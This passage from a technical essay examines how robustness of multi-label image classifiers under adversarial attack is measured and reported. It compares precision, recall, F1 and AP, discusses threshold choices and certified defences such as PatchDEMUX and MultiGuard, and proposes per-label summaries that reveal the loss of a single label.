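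An mAP near 1 is hardly more informative. On PASCAL VOC 2012, ML-CW flipped 95% of the labels and Rank II flipped only 10%, yet their mAPs were 0.9993 and 0.9996. Rank II had probably pushed the true labels below the absent ones while leaving most of the absent ones under 0.5. If so, someone using the final labels would mostly notice missing labels after Rank II, but would get an almost completely inverted list after ML-CW.

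### When the model reports everything

For their attacks designed to make as many labels as possible appear, Liu and colleagues report how often the number of predicted labels reached a given target. They don't report precision or recall, but readers can work out most of both.

They attacked only images that the model labelled correctly, so precision and recall both start at 1. If the model then outputs every label on every image, recall is still 1 for every label that occurs in the set. Pooled precision falls to the average number of true labels per image divided by the number of labels in the dataset, which is 1.293/20, or 6.5%, on their PASCAL VOC 2007 images and 1.641/80, or 2.1%, on their MS-COCO images.

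If an attack makes the model predict a label for every image, recall for that label is 1, but precision falls to the share of attacked images that carry the label. If 10 of 1,000 images show sheep, precision for "sheep" is 0.01. With recall alone, the model would look perfectly robust even though its output is useless.

Precision drops sharply well before the model outputs all 80 labels. On the MS-COCO images, it can be at most 0.33 if the model outputs at least five labels on each image, 0.10 with 17 labels, and 0.025 with 65. Recall is less certain here. The attack tries to make the model output every label, so it raises the scores of the true labels along with the rest, and most of them should stay in the output. But the success count doesn't measure this, and a model that outputs 65 of the 80 labels could still omit the true ones.

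The success rates don't determine AP. The attack may have raised all the scores but kept the true labels on top, which leaves the ranking as good as before, or it may have scrambled the order completely.

Choosing labels by rank instead of by threshold would hide this attack. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* computes precision, recall and F1 from the three highest-scoring labels for each image, so an attack that raises or lowers all of an image's scores without changing their order leaves all three figures unchanged. This rule also limits precision on clean images. If images have 1.641 true labels on average, as those of Liu and colleagues do, pooled top-three precision can't exceed 0.55.

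### When the model never reports a label

If an attack removes a label from every prediction, that label's recall is 0 and its precision is undefined (0/0). The convention for averaging such labels can determine whether the attack appears to have done damage.

For example, a model might have a precision and recall of 0.80 on each of 80 labels before an attack makes it stop predicting 20 of them. The other 60 are unaffected.

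| Treatment of undefined precision | Mean precision | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Leave the label out | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Count it as 1 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

If the model never predicts a label, its precision for that label is undefined. Counting the precision as 1 has some logic, since the model made no false predictions of the label, but then losing a quarter of the labels raises mean precision. Leaving the label out of the mean hides the loss. Counting the precision as 0 shows the loss, but treats a label the model never predicts like one it always predicts wrongly. Recall needs no convention as long as the test set has at least one positive for the label, so a recall of zero is the clearest sign that the model has lost a label.

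Computing F1 from counts, as $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, avoids the problem because the false negatives keep the denominator above zero. But there are two ways to average F1 across labels. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) computes F1 for each label and takes the mean. CF1, which Zhu and colleagues rank among the three most important metrics, instead combines mean precision and mean recall.

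When an attack hides one label and adds another, it matters greatly whether F1 is computed before or after averaging across labels. Suppose "person" ends up with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and "sheep" with a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1. Each label has an F1 of 0.18, so the mean F1 is also 0.18. But CF1, which is computed from mean precision and mean recall, is 0.55, because both means are 0.55 when one label's high score offsets the other's low score.

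### The case against thresholds

*Language-Guided Transformer for Federated Multi-Label Classification* (2023) regards F1 and AP as more comprehensive than precision and recall because precision and recall depend on the threshold. That is a good argument for AP but not for F1, which is calculated from the same thresholded predictions.

Burgert, Ravanbakhsh and Demir (2022), in *On the Effects of Different Types of Label Noise*, make the strongest case against using one threshold for all classes. They trained classifiers on satellite and aerial images with deliberately corrupted labels. When they deleted correct labels, the model's scores for rare classes stayed close to 0. A low threshold could often still separate images with the class from images without it, but the best threshold differed between classes. F1 at one global threshold dropped sharply, while pooled mAP was steadier on two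 of the three datasets. They reported only mAP for the rest of the study.

Part of that steadiness comes from pooling, which gives rare classes little weight. On the Irish part of BigEarthNet, a collection of satellite images, deleting 70% of the labels lowered the baseline's pooled mAP from 0.87 to 0.84, a relative loss of about 3%. The unweighted mean over classes fell from 0.52 to 0.47, or about 10%. So the model had become worse at ranking images for the rare classes, in addition to the change in the scale of its scores.

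Still, the decision was reasonable for studying how much a model can learn from bad labels. If the scores for a class are too low but rank the examples well, whoever deploys the model can first lower the threshold for that class.

The operator sets the threshold before the attacker changes the image. If the attack pushes a label's score from 0.8 to 0.1, it does not help that a threshold of 0.05 would have caught the label. *Personalizing Pre-trained Models* (2021), which does not study attacks, calls dependence on a threshold the only downside of F1 compared with mAP, but notes that the threshold also matters in real use. Certified defences also focus on the labels that the system outputs. Jacob and colleagues, for example, guarantee a minimum precision and recall for those labels.

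AP may also be inadequate as the only measure of robustness because it is a property of the whole dataset. For this reason, *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, advises against AP when performance on single images is important, although it makes AP its default for object detection when a metric should cover many thresholds. Performance on single images matters to an attacker who wants one camera to miss one pedestrian.

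The clean results of Liu and colleagues show how far the two kinds of measure can diverge even without an attack. On MS-COCO, one of their models had an average precision of 0.91 and a micro-averaged F1 of 0.78, while the other had 0.80 and 0.44. The weaker model got 8.6% of its yes-or-no decisions wrong, or about seven labels per image, compared with about one for the better model. It arguably needed a different threshold, but users would get those errors until someone changed it.

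I think the objection is a good reason to avoid using a threshold of 0.5 for every label, but not a good reason to test robustness without thresholds.

### Which threshold to use

A tester can use one fixed threshold, such as 0.5, for all labels, tune a threshold for each label on clean data, or retune those thresholds on the attacked images. These choices can lead to very different conclusions about the same attack.

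A fixed threshold is simple and easy to reproduce, but it can make a label look robust only because the model never predicted it, even before the attack. Suppose the scores for "bicycle" never exceed 0.4, even on photographs of bicycles. At a threshold of 0.5, recall is 0 both before and after the attack, so the measured drop is zero. Burgert and colleagues describe this situation for rare classes. A drop in recall is therefore informative only alongside the clean recall.

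Tuning each label's threshold on clean data removes most of that problem. For each label, *CLIP* (2021), a dataset of hospital discharge notes (not the image model of the same name), picks the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data and applies it unchanged to the test set. This avoids some of the arbitrariness of using 0.5 when labels are imbalanced. A robustness test would use the same thresholds on the attacked test images.

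Tuning a separate threshold for each label isn't always better than tuning one shared threshold. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) compared the two approaches on three multi-label datasets, repeating the training and tuning 20 times. On one of them, a dataset of scenes, the shared threshold did better even on measures that average over labels. A plausible reason is that a threshold tuned on few positives mostly reflects noise. For a label with five validation images, sharing a threshold with other labels may well be safer.

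Retuning after the attack changes what precision and recall measure. Here are the ten images again, with the threshold that gives the highest F1 after each attack:

| Attack | Threshold kept: precision, recall | Threshold retuned: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4, 3/4 | 3/4, 3/4 |
| Top dog to the bottom | 2/3, 1/2 | 1/2, 3/4 |
| Three images without dogs move up | 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2, 3/4 |
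| All scores fall below the threshold | undefined, 0 | 3/4, 3/4 |

After retuning, hiding a dog appears to have had no effect on recall, and the result is the same as for the attack that added false dogs. This must happen because the best threshold depends only on the order of the images, which is the same after both attacks. Retuned precision and recall therefore miss the same effects as AP, and they don't show the uniform fall in scores at all.

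It gets worse if the attack destroys the ranking. When a label with prevalence $p$ has a random ranking and the model predicts it on a share $q$ of the images, precision is about $p$ and recall about $q$, so

$$F1 = \frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

This grows with $q$, so the best choice is to predict the label on every image. The retuned recall is then 1, even though the model can no longer recognise the label at all.

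Retuning also requires the true labels of the attacked images, which an operator doesn't have, and it assumes that all images are under attack. Suppose the ten clean scores run from 0.95 to 0.05, with 0.60 in fourth place and 0.45 in fifth, and an attack divides every score by 20. A threshold of 0.025 would restore the original predictions on the attacked images. But every clean image scores at least 0.05, so at that threshold the model would report a dog in all of them, and precision on clean images would fall to 0.4.

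Precision and recall measured after retuning the thresholds can help diagnose what an attack has done. If retuning restores most of the recall without lowering precision much, the attack has mainly shifted the scores, and the information about the label is still there. If it doesn't, the attack has also damaged the ranking. Knowing this could help someone design a defence, but the retuned figures don't describe how the deployed system performs.

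To measure precision and recall under attack, the best default seems to be thresholds tuned on clean data and then kept fixed, and the attack has to target those same thresholds. In tests by Song and colleagues, ML-CW moved the "person" and "sheep" scores only a little past 0.5 on average, because crossing 0.5 was enough for the attack to succeed. If the deployed threshold for "person" were 0.3, many of those images would still get the label, and recall would look much better than it would against an attacker who knew the threshold and pushed the scores below it.

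## What do the published tests of defences report, and what do their averages leave out?

Precision and recall measured under attack depend on the strength of the attack, including whether it targeted the right thresholds. Certified defences remove this dependence because their bounds hold for every attack in a stated class. Jacob and colleagues and Jia and colleagues present certified defences with lower bounds on precision and recall, but the published figures are averages, with none given for individual labels.

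### Certifying each label separately

PatchDEMUX, a defence by Jacob and colleagues, treats a classifier with 80 labels as 80 separate yes-or-no classifiers. It protects each one with PatchCleanser, an existing single-label defence that uses masks to hide the patch. The masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. The main experiments use 36 masks in a 6 by 6 grid.

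To decide whether an image shows a dog, the defence works in up to three steps:

1. It runs the model on 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave the minority answer and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all the answers for one of these minority masks agree, it returns the minority answer, because that mask has probably covered the patch.
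3. If no minority mask passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

To certify "dog" on a test image, the tester checks that the model's output for "dog" is correct on the clean image under every pair of masks. Suppose it is, and an attacker then adds a patch. One mask covers the patch completely, so with that mask applied, the attacked image is identical to the clean one. The output is therefore correct under the covering mask, whatever second mask is added. If the correct output is in the minority in step 1, the covering mask passes the test in step 2. If it is in the majority, no mask with a wrong output can pass, because adding the covering mask makes the output correct.

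For a label that is present, a certificate means that no patch of the stated size can remove it. For an absent label, it means that no such patch can add it. Let $TP_{lower}$ be the number of present labels with a certificate, $FN_{upper}$ the number of present labels without one, and $FP_{upper}$ the number of absent labels without one. Then

$$\text{certified precision} = \frac{TP_{lower}}{TP_{lower}+FP_{upper}}, \qquad \text{certified recall} = \frac{TP_{lower}}{TP_{lower}+FN_{upper}}.$$

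For example, a model with 20 labels might be given a photograph of a person, a dog and a bicycle. If every label has a certificate except "bicycle" and the absent labels "cat" and "motorbike", certified precision is 2/4 and certified recall is 2/3. The model may do better than this in practice, since a patch may be unable to change a label that has no certificate.

### One patch in one place

Because a patch can only be in one place, it may not be able to change every uncertified label at once. Jacob and colleagues therefore record which patch locations put each of these labels at risk, count the labels at risk at each location, and use the highest count as the new bound. If only a patch on the left could add "cat" and only a patch on the right could add "motorbike", one patch cannot add both. $FP_{upper}$ then falls from 2 to 1, and certified precision rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

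The location that causes the most false negatives may differ from the one that causes the most false positives. The main results assume the worst location for each kind of error, even if no single patch could achieve both. The supplement also gives bounds for attackers who want only one kind of error, here in percent for MS-COCO:

| Bound | Certified precision at 50% certified recall | Certified AP |
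|---|---|---|
| Each label certified separately | 51.0 | 41.8 |
| Worst location for each kind of error | 56.0 | 44.9 |
| Attacker wants only false negatives | 58.2 | 46.0 |
| Attacker wants only false positives | 62.1 | 49.5 |

The 3.1-point difference between 41.8 and 44.9 doesn't represent protection for any particular label. Certifying labels separately produces a list of the safe labels in each image, so one could easily compute how often "person" is safe in images of people. The tighter bound guarantees only that some of the remaining labels will be right. An attacker who cares only about "person" can put the patch wherever that label is vulnerable.

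### What a certified AP of 44.9 contains

These are the main results on MS-COCO, with a patch of about 2% of the image area:

| Model and test | Precision at 25% recall | At 50% | At 75% | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean images | 99.9 | 99.7 | 96.1 | 91.1 |
| Defended, clean images | 99.9 | 99.2 | 87.8 | 85.3 |
| Defended, certified | 95.7 | 56.0 | 26.4 | 44.9 |

On clean images, the defence lowers AP by 6 points and raises the median time per image from 0.03 to 5.7 seconds. The certified row has a much wider spread, and its AP of 44.9 averages a bound close to clean performance with one that guarantees very little.

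Since MS-COCO images carry about 2.9 labels on average, the certified precisions translate into numbers of labels per image:

| Certified recall | True labels guaranteed per image | False labels per image, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 6.1 |

An operator who needs a few reliable labels could use the strictest of these settings with confidence, but one who needs to find three quarters of the objects would have to accept that a patch might fill the output with false labels. The average of 44.9 is of little use to either operator. In that average, the attacker also gets a new patch for every threshold, whereas a deployed system normally has one threshold.

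The figure is also not comparable with most other APs, because Jacob and colleagues compute it only over recalls from 25% to 100%. They join the points with straight lines and divide the area by 0.75. Below 25%, some of the necessary thresholds were so close to 1 that rounding errors appeared. But that is the best part of the certified curve. If certified precision is at least 95.7% there, AP over the full range would be at least

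$$0.25 \times 95.7 + 0.75 \times 44.9 = 57.6.$$

The same correction raises the undefended model's clean AP only from 91.1 to about 93.3, so the gap between the two shrinks from 46 points to at most 36.

All these figures are micro-averaged, and neither the paper nor its supplement gives results for individual labels. If one common label accounted for a third of all positives and had a certified recall of 100%, the other 79 labels would need a combined certified recall of only 25% for the pooled figure to reach 50%. If a label with 1% of the positives lost all its certificates, pooled recall would fall by at most one percentage point.

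Certified recall probably differs widely between labels. Jacob and colleagues attribute the low certified curve partly to masks that hide objects, since many objects in MS-COCO are small. Their model takes images 384 pixels wide, in which a 2% patch is about 54 pixels wide. Each mask has to be about 109 pixels wide for six masks in each direction to cover every possible position of the patch, so each one hides about 8% of the image area. A single mask can completely hide an object smaller than that, leaving only the surroundings as evidence for its label. Labels such as "fork" and "mouse" may therefore have far lower certified recall than "train" or "bed".

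Larger patches require larger masks, so the bound weakens quickly as the patch grows. Jacob and colleagues tested four patch sizes on a model without extra training on masked images:

| Patch size | Clean AP | Certified precision at 50% certified recall | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 85.7 | 66.4 | 51.2 |
| 2% | 83.8 | 43.7 | 38.0 |
| 8% | 80.1 | 23.0 | 19.7 |
| 32% | 70.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

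Training on masked images raised the certified AP for a 2% patch from 38.0 to the 44.9 in the main results.

On PASCAL VOC, certified AP was 56.0, and certified precision was 75.7 at 50% certified recall. Jacob and colleagues suggest that VOC is easier because it has fewer labels, which also leaves fewer absent labels for a patch to add. Accounting for the patch's single location added only 1.1 points on VOC.

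### Certifying a number of labels

MultiGuard, the defence of Jia and colleagues, protects against small changes spread over the whole image. It makes 1,000 copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and runs an ordinary classifier on every copy to get its top $k'$ labels. From these results, it estimates each label's probability of appearing in the top $k'$, then outputs the $k$ labels with the highest probabilities.

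An attack of $L_2$ size $R$ can shift these probabilities only by a limited amount, because the noise is much larger in total than the attack. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a label has probability $p$ on the clean image, its probability on the attacked image lies between

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + R/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At least $e$ true labels are certain to stay in the output if the $e$-th highest lower bound among the true labels exceeds the $(k-e+1)$-th highest upper bound among the absent ones.

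Suppose $k$ is 3, $k'$ is 1, and $R$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5. A photograph shows a person and a dog, with these probabilities:

| Label | Present? | Probability on the clean image | Worst case under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | yes | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| dog | yes | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| cat | no | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| sheep | no | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| horse | no | 0.01 | 0.09 |

An attacker would need three absent labels above "person" to push both true labels out of the top three. Only "cat" can rise above "person", so at least one true label stays in the top three. The attacker may be able to push out "dog", since "cat" and "sheep" can both rise above it. The certified number is therefore 1.

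These bounds are still too cautious, because they let every absent label reach its maximum at the same time. With $k' = 1$ the probabilities add up to 1, so a gain for one label leaves less for the others. MultiGuard's full theorem uses this constraint to consider several labels jointly. The benefit was large on PASCAL VOC 2007, with $R = 0.5$ and $k = 3$:

| Method | Certified precision | Certified recall | Certified F1 |
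|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier single-label defence, applied to each label | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard without the joint bounds | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

Jia and colleagues explain the advantage over the earlier defence with an image that has two true labels. An attacker may be able to remove either one, but find it much harder to remove both. We can therefore infer little about any particular label from the extra 15 points of recall, because the additional guarantee, as with a single patch, is that some true label survives, without specifying which.

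Unlike AP, top-$k$ precision and recall describe a fixed number of outputs, with no threshold to vary. For one image with $d$ true labels, certified precision is $e/k$ and certified recall is $e/d$. Neither depends on how a label's scores rank across images. Jia and colleagues average them over images, so their recall weights labels as per-image AP does.

A fixed $k$ also limits precision, as it does for other top-3 figures. With $k = 3$, a certified precision of 31.3% corresponds to 0.94 guaranteed labels per image, which is considerably better than 31.3% sounds. For MS-COCO, the default $k$ is 10 and images have 2.9 true labels on average, so precision averaged over images can't exceed about 29%.

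Even if the method identified the surviving labels, the tests would be too small to assess rare ones. Jia and colleagues test on 500 random images from each collection, so a label present in 1% of images would have about five positives. If that label survived on all five, a 95% confidence interval for its certified recall would still extend down to 48%.

### Seven models, two rankings

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* reports mAP beside precision, recall and F1 for the three highest-scoring labels, on the same attacked images. It compares the original CLIP with six adversarially trained versions, including one trained with its own method, UCAT. UCAT trains the model to keep the labels' relative scores and their overall strength the same under attack. All the training used single-label images, and the tests used MS-COCO.

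These are the results under an attack with 100 steps, with ranks in brackets:

| Model | mAP, budget 1/255 | F1 | mAP, budget 4/255 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 17.7 (7) | 25.5 (7) | 3.8 (7) | 3.9 (7) |
| TeCoA | 37.3 (4) | 30.6 (6) | 17.6 (1) | 19.9 (2) |
| FARE | 29.2 (6) | 33.9 (2) | 8.1 (6) | 13.4 (6) |
| PMG-AFT | 29.8 (5) | 32.7 (5) | 8.8 (5) | 13.6 (5) |
| TGA-ZSR | 38.2 (1) | 33.4 (4) | 15.2 (2) | 18.9 (3) |
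| Comp-TGA | 37.6 (3) | 33.5 (3) | 13.6 (4) | 18.3 (4) |
| UCAT | 37.6 (2) | 37.0 (1) | 14.6 (3) | 21.6 (1) |

The original CLIP ranks last by both mAP and F1. At the smaller budget, the two measures otherwise rank the models very differently. FARE is second to last by mAP but second best by F1, and the rank correlation over the seven models is only 0.46. The correlation rises to 0.89 at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, although at 4/255 TeCoA leads by mAP and UCAT leads by F1.

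Precision and recall add nothing to F1 here, because every image gets exactly three predictions, which keeps precision at about 0.975 times recall throughout the results. If $N$ images carry 2.925 labels on average and the model correctly predicts $T$ of those labels, pooled precision is $T/(3N)$ and pooled recall is $T/(2.925N)$. Anything that lowers one lowers the other by the same proportion, so we can't use these figures to distinguish attacks that remove labels from attacks that add them.

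The paper attributes the disagreement to the lower part of the ranking. UCAT keeps the most relevant labels near the top, which helps F1, whereas mAP also depends on how well the model orders uncertain and rare labels. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't define its mAP, and the comparison between FARE and TeCoA at 1/255 has at least two possible explanations.

If mAP is the mean over labels, FARE may have protected common labels well and rare ones badly. It would then compare well on pooled F1 but not on mAP. Or FARE may have ranked images worse for nearly every label while keeping the true labels near the top within each image. The AP for each label would help decide between these explanations, because the losses would fall mainly on rare labels under the first and on most labels under the second.

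An additional test used PGD to raise the total loss over all labels. The paper calls this a stronger attack, but the results suggest otherwise. At a budget of 1/255, it lowered the original CLIP's F1 only from 45.9 to 40.9, while the attack in the table lowered it to 25.5. TeCoA's precision rose from 33.7 on clean images to 39.1 on attacked ones, and its mAP was higher at 2/255 than at 1/255. A strong attack should produce neither of these TeCoA results, because an attacker can always leave an image alone or use less than the full budget. Rankings from this test are therefore much weaker evidence about the defences.

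### Unequal protection in single-label models

Single-label studies do publish robustness for each class, and the differences are large. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, measured an average robust accuracy of 51% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but only 23% for the worst class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average was 28% and the worst class was at zero.

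Some classes are harder to classify even without an attack, but adversarial training widened the gap. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained model averaged 82% accuracy and reached 63% on its worst class, about three quarters of the average. Under attack, its worst-class accuracy was less than half its average accuracy.

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so a shortage of training examples can't explain the gap. In *WAT*, Li and Liu (2023) found a similar gap with TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, which scored 46% on average and 23% on the worst class. They credit Benz and colleagues with showing in 2020 that adversarial training produces larger gaps than ordinary training even on balanced data.

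Pethick and colleagues then tried to help the weakest classes. Their method, CFOL, chooses the class of each training image at random but raises the odds of classes on which the model has recently done badly. Half of the probability is always divided evenly among all classes, so none disappears from training.

| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial training | CFOL |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 51.4% | 50.1% |
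| Two worst classes | 24.0% | 33.0% |
| Worst class | 23.5% | 32.0% |

CFOL raised the worst-class accuracy by more than a third, but its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 50.1 against 51.4. The other eight classes must have lost at least 3.8 points each on average to produce that lower figure. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use, but a reader who saw only the two averages would not know about it.

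The trade-off isn't always so steep. When Li and Liu increased one weak class's training weight from 0.05 to 0.15, worst-class accuracy rose by 23.1% and average accuracy fell by 0.09%. Increasing the weight further, to 0.25, lowered both. They propose a score that adds the relative gain for the worst class to the relative change in the average. CFOL scores 0.34, from a gain of 0.36 for the worst class and a loss of 0.02 in the average.

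Applying these results to multi-label models is an inference. In a single-label model the classes compete, so an attacker can make the model miss a cat by raising the score for "dog" above the score for "cat". A multi-label model can output both labels, so the attacker has to push the score for "cat" below its own threshold. The accuracy of a class in these studies is its recall, so it doesn't measure how often an attack adds that class to other images, which is a separate risk for each label in a multi-label model.

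Still, the single-label gap makes it unwise to assume that a defence protects every label equally. The gap appeared even with balanced classes, and labels in multi-label collections also differ greatly in prevalence and object size. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) continues the single-label work. A multi-label version of these experiments would need to measure each label's precision and recall, both under attacks on that label and under a joint attack.

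### Balancing the classes in object detection

Object detectors are closer to multi-label classifiers, because one image can contain objects of several classes, though a detector also has to draw a box around each object. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, noticed that an ordinary attack on a detector often leaves some objects correctly detected. The attack uses a loss averaged over all the boxes matched to objects, so a class with many boxes can dominate the loss.

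Their solution is to average within each class before averaging over classes. Let $B_k$ be the set of matched boxes for class $k$, and $K$ the number of classes in the image. The mean loss for one class, and the total loss $L$, are

$$m_k = \frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{b \in B_k}\big(\ell_{cls}(b)+\ell_{reg}(b)\big), \qquad L = \frac{m_1+\dots+m_K}{K},$$

where $\ell_{cls}(b)$ measures the error in the class of box $b$ and $\ell_{reg}(b)$ the error in its position. If nine matched boxes belong to people and one to a dog, the dog contributes a tenth of the ordinary loss but half of this one.

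They also cap each object's loss, so the attack gains nothing from worsening a detection that is already wrong. Yang and colleagues had found the same wasted effort in attacks on multi-label classifiers. Training on these more even attacks is meant to make the detector more evenly robust.

The new loss differs from the old one as a mean over labels differs from a pooled average. The choice of average affects how a report describes the classes, and in training it also affects which classes the defence protects. To confirm that protection has become more even, readers need the AP of each class before and after the defence.

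AP is calculated differently in detection than in classification. A detector ranks boxes instead of whole images, and a box counts as correct only if its class is right and it overlaps a real object closely enough. A second box on the same object usually counts as a false positive. An object with no correct box contributes zero to AP, so a detector that finds three of four dogs, with no false positives, has an AP of 0.75.

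A classifier gives every image a score, so even the worst ranking leaves its AP above zero. A detector's AP for "dog" can fall to zero if an attack removes every dog box. Detection AP therefore shows the complete loss of a category more clearly than classification AP, but only if it is published for each category.

### Measures by study

The classification studies of defences differ in both what they measure and how finely they report it:

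| Study | Task | Measures of robustness | Averaging | Results by label or class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues | Multi-label | Certified precision at three levels of certified recall, certified AP | Pooled over labels and images | None |
| Jia and colleagues | Multi-label | Certified top-$k$ precision, recall and F1 | Mean over images | None, since the certificate is a count |
| *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* | Multi-label test on MS-COCO | mAP, top-3 precision, recall and F1 | Top-3 figures pooled, mAP undefined | None for MS-COCO |
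| Pethick and colleagues | Single-label | Average, worst-20% and worst-class accuracy | Mean over images | Every class on CIFAR-10 |
| Li and Liu | Single-label | Average and worst-class accuracy | Mean over images | Every class on CIFAR-10 |

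## How can a robustness result be reported so that the loss of a single label is visible?

The simplest remedy is to publish a result for every label. This takes little extra work, because anyone who reports mAP has already computed the AP of each label. *Metrics reloaded* treats each label in a multi-label problem separately and warns that one figure for all classes can hide poor performance on one of them. But two tables of 80 labels are hard to compare by eye, so readers also need summaries that change noticeably when a single label fails.

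In the following invented case, defences A and B face the same attack on 5,000 photographs. Every label has an AP of 0.90 on the clean photographs with either defence. These are the APs under attack:

| Label | Images with the label | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| car | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| dog | 500 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| sheep | 250 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| bicycle | 50 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
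| **mAP** | | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Defence B protects four labels better than defence A does and loses "bicycle" almost completely, but the robust mAP is the same.

### Summaries that react to the weakest label

The AP of the worst label is 0.60 for A and 0.04 for B, so B's loss of a label is obvious. But this figure leaves out the other four labels, so a defence with an AP of 0.05 on "bicycle" and 0.45 on each of the others would score higher than B, although B is far more useful.

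A low quantile is less extreme than the minimum, but it can miss the loss of a single label. If 80 labels each have an AP of 0.74 and one of them drops to 0.04, the 5% quantile stays at 0.74, while the mean of the lowest eight APs falls from 0.74 to 0.65.

The geometric mean uses every label and gives more weight to low values:

$$GM = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{C} AP_j\Big)^{1/C}.$$

The geometric mean of the labels' average precisions is 0.60 for A and 0.41 for B. Researchers who evaluate search engines adopted this measure for a similar problem, in which queries, which they call topics, take the place of labels. *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track* (Voorhees, 2005), a report from a series of search engine evaluations, reports that the measure gave suitable emphasis to badly served topics and was more stable than the track's earlier measures for such topics when the number of topics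 was the same. It was the main measure in the 2005 track (Voorhees, 2006, *Overview of the TREC 2005 Robust Retrieval Track*).

The geometric mean depends on ratios, so a rise in AP from 0.05 to 0.1 counts as much as one from 0.25 to 0.5, as *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) points out. This makes it sensitive to small changes in low APs. If B's AP for "bicycle" fell from 0.04 to 0.02, B's geometric mean would drop from 0.41 to 0.36, although hardly any user would notice the difference. In object detection, where AP can be zero, a single class with zero AP makes the geometric mean zero.

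The geometric mean also dilutes a loss when there are many labels, but less than mAP does. In the example with 80 labels, the failure of one label lowers the geometric mean from 0.74 to 0.71 and mAP from 0.74 to 0.73.

A more basic objection is that a geometric mean requires a ratio scale, on which "twice as good" has a fixed meaning. AP has no such scale, since 0.10 is ten times the chance level for one label and equal to the chance level for another. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) recounts that the information scientist Robertson considered this problem, noted that the arithmetic and geometric means may lead to different conclusions, and decided that neither was intrinsically more valid.

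In practice, the geometric mean often agrees with the ordinary mean (mAP). *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021) found that search models with a higher ordinary mean generally had a higher geometric mean too. The geometric mean is therefore most useful when it disagrees with mAP, as it does for A and B, because readers then know to look at the individual labels.

### Falls, failures and costs

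Subtracting each label's attacked AP from its clean AP separates the effect of the attack from weaknesses the model already had. Defence A loses 0.30 on every label, while B loses 0.16 on four labels and 0.86 on the fifth. A plot with one point per label makes the large loss easy to see. The median alone would hide it and make B look better, because B's median loss is 0.16 and A's is 0.30.

An operator may prefer to know how many labels have become unusable. Suppose that, with thresholds tuned on clean data, A's recall under attack is 0.55 for each of five labels, and B's is 0.70 for four of them and 0.02 for "bicycle". If the minimum acceptable recall is 0.50, A has no failed labels and B has one. If the minimum is 0.60, A has five and B still has one. Because the count depends on the minimum, the tester should set it before seeing the results, and name the labels that fall below it. For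 an attack that adds labels, the tester should make a similar count using precision.

Such counts can reveal differences that a ranking measure misses. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) describe a toolbox for comparing a model's performance between groups of patients, and apply it to a chest X-ray classifier. For the label "No finding", specificity (the share of negatives that the model correctly leaves unlabelled) differed significantly between racial groups at a shared threshold, but the area under the ROC curve did not.

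*Metrics reloaded* recommends a weighted average when some classes matter more than others. In a car, "bicycle" and "person" might each have a weight of 5 and the other labels a weight of 1. B's weighted mean is then 0.47 and A's is 0.60. On a farm, with a weight of 6 for "sheep" and 1 for every other label, B's weighted mean would be 0.67, which is higher than A's.

When misses and false alarms do different amounts of harm, *Metrics reloaded* suggests Expected Cost. For one label with prevalence $p$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, it is

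$$EC = c_{miss}\,p\,(1-R) + c_{false}\,(1-p)\,F,$$

where $c_{miss}$ and $c_{false}$ are the costs of the two errors. If B misses 49 bicycles at a cost of 100 each and reports three false ones at a cost of 1, the expected cost is 4,903/5,000, or 0.98 per photograph. People will disagree about such costs, which is another reason to publish the error counts for each label so that readers can apply their own.

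### Allowing for prevalence

Defence A also fails on "person". Its AP for that label under attack is 0.60, about what random scores would give, because the label applies to 3,000 of the 5,000 photographs. This failure is not visible in the mAP, the AP of the worst label or the geometric mean.

Measuring each label's AP relative to chance makes the loss of a single label visible. If $p_j$ is the prevalence of label $j$, the adjusted score $(AP_j - p_j)/(1 - p_j)$ is 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking, and negative for a ranking worse than guessing.

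| Label | Defence A, adjusted | Defence B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| person | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| car | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| dog | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| sheep | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| bicycle | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| **Mean** | 0.45 | 0.50 |

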